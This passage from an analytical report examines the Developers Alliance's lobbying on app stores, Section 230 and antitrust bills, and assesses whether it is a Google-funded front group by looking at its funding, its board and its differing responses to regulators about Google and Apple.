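The Alliance filed a Supreme Court brief in *Gonzalez v. Google*. According to its law firm, ArentFox Schiff, the brief described how search, moderation and recommendation systems work and argued that Congress meant to protect companies' ability to moderate content. In December 2022 the Alliance also joined CCIA, NetChoice, ACT and other groups in a brief in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In May 2023 the court ruled that the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* had not shown that the platforms aided a terrorist attack. It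 declined to decide the Section 230 question in *Gonzalez*, which left the existing protection in place.

Small developers have a strong interest in this protection. The developer of an app with reviews or chat could be sued over one user's message, and even a successful defence might cost more than a small company earns in a year. Google can afford far more litigation but also hosts far more content, so its interests overlap with those of small developers more here than in the dispute over store commissions.

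They diverge again on two antitrust proposals from 2021. According to the State Bar of Michigan, the proposals grew out of a 16-month House investigation. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would stop large platforms from favouring their own products or limiting competitors' access to key features. It did not reach a floor vote in 2022, and Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Criticizes U.S. Antitrust Bill That Targets the App Store* (2026).

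The Open App Markets Act is narrower and would let people choose app stores other than Apple's and Google's. The first version did not become law, and senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in June 2025. PYMNTS's *US House Bill Seeks to Open Apple and Google App Stores* describes a similar House bill, the App Store Freedom Act, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

In June 2026 ACT (2026) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, led more than 30 organisations and individuals in opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. They argued that it would restrict companies because of their size, without proof of market dominance, and make ordinary product design legally risky. ACT's general counsel, Graham Dufault, said that the DMA had already shifted costs onto smaller developers, who rely on a trusted store to find customers. His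 argument addresses part of what Ward left out, since a little-known developer may lose more than a famous one if people become wary of downloading apps.

The Developers Alliance's criticism of the DMA suggests it would dislike similar rules in the United States. ACT is a separate organisation, so its campaign is not evidence of what the Alliance told Congress about either bill.

State laws can put duties directly on developers, which the Alliance had complained about in the case of Colorado's AI law. Its 2026 website listed age verification as a priority but did not set out a detailed position. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 requiring app stores to check users' ages and pass the information to developers. Under such laws, even the maker of a simple calculator app may have to receive and protect data about children that it never wanted. Google and Apple would have to run the checks, so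 store owners and developers both have reasons to object, though they may disagree about who should check ages.

### The developers who want stricter rules

On 8 September 2026 the Coalition for App Fairness and 17 other organisations wrote to the Commission about Apple's new EU terms, due to take effect on 1 October. The Coalition's *Open Letter* (2026) announces the letter and its main demands. The signatories included the European Games Developer Federation, the start-up association France Digitale, the consumer group Euroconsumers and ARTICLE 19, but not the Developers Alliance.

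The signatories objected to a 15 percent fee on purchases that customers make after a developer steers them outside the App Store. Developers pay this fee on top of their own card-processing costs. The signatories accepted that Apple might charge for first bringing a customer to a developer, but thought 15 percent was far more than this service was worth. The Commission had fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for breaking the steering rule.

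Apple also planned a 5 percent commission on transactions in apps distributed outside its store. Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple's new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026) reported that the signatories noted that Windows and Linux have no equivalent charge. This shows that an operating system can exist without one, but the comparison is limited because Microsoft also earns money from Windows licences. The signatories complained that the Commission had signalled its approval informally, which left developers unsure whether the case was over. They asked for a consultation and a formal decision with reasons.

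The coalition also has powerful members. They include Spotify, Epic Games (the maker of *Fortnite*) and Match Group (the owner of Tinder), according to Mobilegamer.biz. These companies sell subscriptions or virtual goods to millions of people, so a small cut in commission could save them a lot of money. A small studio that sells a game would also benefit. The maker of a free app that earns money from advertising might gain nothing, and could lose money if the store replaced the lost revenue with a fee per download.

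ACT makes this objection in *Competition Principles for a Thriving App Economy*, which accuses a "tiny subset of dominant app makers" of seeking laws that would push distribution costs onto the smallest ones. A group of small app companies also signed a letter from ACT (2022) opposing both US antitrust bills on privacy and security grounds. The coalition published a survey in which 80 percent of developers supported the Open App Markets Act and 13 percent opposed it, PYMNTS reported. The coalition was campaigning for the bill at the time, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but it did ask developers about a particular bill.

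## Is it fair to call it a front for Big Tech?

The Developers Alliance receives money from Google and usually sides with it on app stores and Android, so critics have good reason to be suspicious. But the term "front group" also implies that the funder controls the group, or that the group misleads people about whom it serves. The evidence for either is much weaker. The best-documented cases concern other organisations, and one published accusation against the Alliance relies on incomplete records.

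### Who makes the charge

Watchdogs make the charge while the digital industry is spending more on EU lobbying. Its spending grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, works with both. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* accuses large technology companies of funding groups that claim to represent small firms but defend their funders' interests. Critics call this astroturfing. Max Bank, a former LobbyControl campaigner, told SOMO that such groups create an illusion of broad support. SOMO's examples are ACT, Allied for Startups and the Connected Commerce Council (3C).

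The American Economic Liberties Project, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, called the Developers Alliance a front for Big Tech in 2022. Its analyst Krista Brown grouped the Alliance with ACT and 3C and called ACT "simply the latest organization exposed as a Big Tech front group", according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. Her evidence was that ACT had taken positions that hurt developers and suited Apple, which is not evidence about the Alliance.

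The critics also have political aims. The American Economic Liberties Project favours breaking up large technology companies, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The three European watchdogs want tougher enforcement of the DMA and more Commission staff to enforce it. They also want to bar groups that clearly act as fronts from attending Commission workshops in person. Much of the critics' data comes from public registers, and their aims do not make it wrong. But "front group" is a judgement, and the critics would benefit if lawmakers stopped listening to the groups they criticise.

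### The workshop study and its correction

In March 2024 the Commission held public workshops where gatekeepers explained how they were complying with the DMA and took questions. It asked registrants to declare any ties to these companies. In *Uncovering Big Tech’s hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank examined who had signed up.

They obtained the list of participants through a freedom of information request and used software to clean up the names. They then looked for ties in lobbying databases, organisations' websites and gatekeepers' disclosures of the groups they fund. Of nearly 4,000 registrations, 848 (about one in five) came from organisations with ties to a gatekeeper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). More than half of these were from law firms. Of the 188 participants from trade associations, 66 represented bodies with Big Tech funding or members.

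The study lists the Developers Alliance among the associations with Alphabet as a member that had people registered for Alphabet's own workshop. These associations had 13 people registered, alongside 48 Alphabet employees, 24 lawyers and 28 outside lobbyists. The 13 came from at least seven associations, so only a few can have been from the Alliance. The study also names the Alliance among associations that did not disclose their ties to gatekeepers.

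This accusation of non-disclosure is unreliable. After publication, the three watchdogs learned that the Commission had given them incomplete documents, which left out what most participants had declared about their affiliations. CCIA, which they had also accused, sent them credible proof on 17 December 2024 that it had declared its ties. They removed CCIA from the text and added a correction acknowledging that many registrants had disclosed their links. The sentence about the Developers Alliance remains, but it relies on the same incomplete records, and no later document seems to settle what the Alliance declared.

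The correction also undermines the study's wider claim that most participants with ties to Big Tech had not disclosed them. Silva and colleagues maintain that their conclusions are still accurate. That may be true of the number of participants with ties, which they established from other sources. The finding that Alphabet is a member of the Alliance still holds because it also came from other sources, and the Alliance had already confirmed it in court.

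According to the study, a tie to a gatekeeper can be very weak. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, received 1.5 percent of its annual budget from Apple and still filed complaints about Apple's compliance with the DMA. The Alliance's place on the list shows a connection to Alphabet, but we need other evidence to judge how that connection affects its lobbying.

### Groups with stronger evidence against them

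Apple provides more than half of ACT's funding, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In 2023, after pressure from LobbyControl, ACT confirmed that Apple supplied half of its $13.5 million budget. A Bloomberg report, carried in The Star as *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022), put Apple's share higher. It cited four former employees who said that Apple, a sponsor rather than a member, had a dominant role behind the scenes in shaping ACT's positions. ACT told SOMO that its sponsors had no input or authority over its positions. It also said that someone had paid a former employee to mislead journalists, but that claim does not explain the accounts of the other three.

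ACT also intervened for Apple in a Paris commercial court in 2022, in a dispute over Apple's treatment of app developers, whom ACT claims to represent. The court eventually fined Apple €1 million for imposing abusive terms on French developers. France's economy ministry called ACT's intervention "purely opportunistic, dilatory and unnecessary". The Alliance supported Google in the Android case, but that case was mainly about contracts with phone makers.

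Allied for Startups' funders include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 the EU Transparency Register made the group correct its entry after a complaint from the watchdogs. According to LobbyControl, the group had underreported its lobbying budget for years. The group told SOMO that sponsors do not influence its positions and that startups everywhere depend on money from US investors and technology companies.

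3C is the clearest example of astroturfing. During the DMA negotiations, it sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted these businesses, most did not remember signing. SOMO found that a lobbying firm ran 3C and that Google paid for its EU work. 3C replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website, but that does not explain why most of the businesses did not remember signing.

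There is no sign that the Alliance has used developers' names in this way, although it has thousands of free members to draw on. It sometimes claims to speak for far more people than have joined. In its *Comments On The CMA's Mobile Ecosystems Market Study Interim Report* (2022), the Alliance told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that its perspective was that of "the millions of developers around the world" who depend on a fair market for apps, but put its network at more than 70,000.

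### Who pays

The Alliance acknowledges that Google helps fund it. It did so most recently in its *Response to the Consultation on Steering Conduct Requirement for Google’s Mobile Platform*, sent to the CMA in the summer of 2026. A Gizmodo article on who funds technology policy groups listed Facebook as a dues-paying member alongside Google. The article uses Facebook's old name, so it probably dates from before the company became Meta in October 2021.

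Meta may have left since then, and its interests conflict with Google's on app stores. In April 2025, Meta, Spotify and Match Group started a group to lobby against Apple and Google in Washington (Birnbaum, 2025, *Meta, app makers launch Washington lobby to fight Apple and Google*).

We do not know how much of the Alliance's budget comes from Google. Apple provides half of ACT's budget, but without a similar figure for the Alliance, we cannot tell whether it could survive losing Google's money. That matters more than whether Google pays it anything. Google lists ACT and 3C among the groups it funds, but it also lists Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that criticised the technology industry's dominance of an EU expert group on AI.

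The Alliance does not consistently tell regulators where its money comes from. Its 2026 response about Google has a funding note at the end. The Developers Alliance's *Response to the Consultation on Steering Conduct Requirement for Apple's Mobile Platform* has none, although Google, as Apple's competitor, has an interest in how the CMA treats Apple. The Alliance's 2022 comments covered both companies and did not mention Google's funding. In them, the Alliance said it had intervened in the Android case "in support of the Android ecosystem", whereas the General Court listed it as supporting Google, so a reader at the CMA could easily have missed the Alliance's connection to Google.

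### Who decides

Google's Don Dodge sat on the Alliance's founding board, and Google may have had a seat much more recently. ProPublica lists a Kareem Ghanem as an unpaid director in 2022, 2023 and 2024. A Google public policy director with the same name set out the company's ideas for a child-safety law in March 2025 in *Google’s legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online* (Ghanem, 2025), but the match is based only on the name.

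If they are the same person, a Google policy director helped oversee the Alliance when it signed the November 2023 statement on the AI Act. That would make the charge more credible, but the director would still have held only one of eight board seats. Todd Moore of TMSOFT, another founding director, appears in every return that lists directors. A funder's representative can have more influence than one vote, because other directors know the group may lose income if the funder leaves. There are no public minutes or voting records to show whether this happened.

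The Chamber of Progress, a similarly funded US group whose partners include Amazon and Google, said in 2021 that these partners would have no board seats and no authority over its policies. Critics called it a front group anyway. The Alliance did not keep funders off its own board in its early years, when Dodge was a director.

The three app developers on the advisory board give the Alliance some independent voices. One of them, Adri Ofman, said that policy discussions too often left out small app developers, according to Hainzinger. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the Alliance as a developers' group in name only, but they only advise. The claim that it is a front also seems to lack testimony from former employees comparable to the accounts Bloomberg gathered about ACT.

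### Does it ever oppose Google?

In 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Apple and Google to allow steering. The Alliance responded separately on each company. Comparing the two responses is useful because Google funds the Alliance, while Apple is not among its known funders.

| Subject | Response on Google | Response on Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Need for change | Evaluate Google's new billing options before imposing rules | Apple must make "more substantial changes" |
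| Alternative payments | Google's design appears fair | Developers should have the right to show other options beside Apple's |
| Links out of the app | Only to pages the developer controls | The same, but Apple must not use this to obstruct established payment companies |
| Fees | No cap based on costs | No cap based on costs, but fees should keep steering commercially viable |

The Alliance asked for changes from Apple and none from Google. One innocent explanation is that Google had already gone further than Apple. On 30 June 2026, Google introduced options in the UK that, according to the Alliance, let developers stop using Google Play's billing system entirely. A group with no ties to Google could reasonably want Apple to match this.

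But the Alliance judged the new options generously. It argued for delaying regulation because it was too early for firm conclusions about them, yet in the same response it judged that they already met the needs of developers interested in steering. The British consumer group Which? supported the rules for both companies in its *Response to the CMA’s proposed conduct requirements for steering* (2026) and warned that steering fees could remain unfairly high.

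Developers and app stores have opposing interests on fees. The Alliance welcomed lower fees and quoted independent developers who felt that "every percent counts when you're small". It then argued that a cap based on costs would discourage Google from investing in security and AI tools, which could happen if the cap were very low. But we would expect a group that represents the people paying the fees to say how much lower they should be, and the Alliance did not propose a figure for either company.

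The Commission's final decision that Google had broken the DMA's steering rule also divided developers' groups. The Coalition for App Fairness welcomed the decision in *Commission confirms Google’s anti-steering practices violate the Digital Markets Act*. The Alliance told the CMA that it had "deep concerns" and repeated its objection to links to content that developers do not own.

The Alliance came closest to criticising Google in its *Comments on the CMA's Statement of Issues*, an undated response to an investigation of mobile browsers and cloud gaming. It said it was unacceptable for platform owners to take over attractive app markets by building their own products into the operating system or making them the default. It also wanted app stores to review apps more transparently and consistently, and to let developers distribute web apps through them. These points apply to Google as well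 as Apple.

Despite these criticisms, the Alliance did not support strong remedies. It argued that choice screens, which ask users to pick a browser or search engine, favour brands people already know. It also urged the CMA to use "extreme caution" in treating technical decisions as commercial ones. Its objection to defaults fits poorly with its support for Google in the Android case, which was partly about pre-installed apps. However, its own arguments in the appeal mostly concerned other parts of the contracts.

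The Alliance is noticeably harder on Apple than on Google in these documents, so "front for Big Tech" is too broad. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the Alliance rarely asks Google for anything Google has not already offered.

### The Alliance's defence

The Alliance says in its 2026 funding note that it forms its positions "independent of any funder oversight". In 2022 it told the CMA that "it is not our purpose to defend any particular company". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, has made a similar argument about its own work. It told SOMO that it was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" to think it would reach different conclusions without this money.

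SOMO replied that a group can believe in its own analysis and still receive money because the analysis helps the funder. On this view, Google doesn't need to tell the Alliance what to say. It can keep paying a group it agrees with, and the money lets that group hire staff and respond to consultations that unfunded developers never hear about. The Alliance's statement of independence could be completely true without answering this criticism.

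The Alliance's argument that developers depend on platforms is more persuasive. It says Google Play handles taxes and payments in more than 195 markets, which a two-person studio would struggle to do alone. Like ACT, it has also argued that little-known developers would suffer most if people lost trust in apps. A sincere developers' group could oppose some app-store rules for these reasons.

The argument is weaker against steering, because developers who like Google Play's payment system can keep using it. The Alliance itself made this distinction in 2022, when it welcomed measures that added payment options and objected only to removing the store's own system.

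The Alliance also said in 2022 that it could not support the CMA's aim of limiting Apple's and Google's power over developers. It acknowledged that this aim was "couched in developer self-interest", but thought the CMA had ignored the health of the wider ecosystem. Some developers would agree, and others would prefer to pay less commission. In its comments on browsers, the Alliance accepted that developers' views are mixed and often reflect their immediate commercial interests. In 2026 it reported positive feedback on Google's new billing options but did not say how many developers it had heard from.
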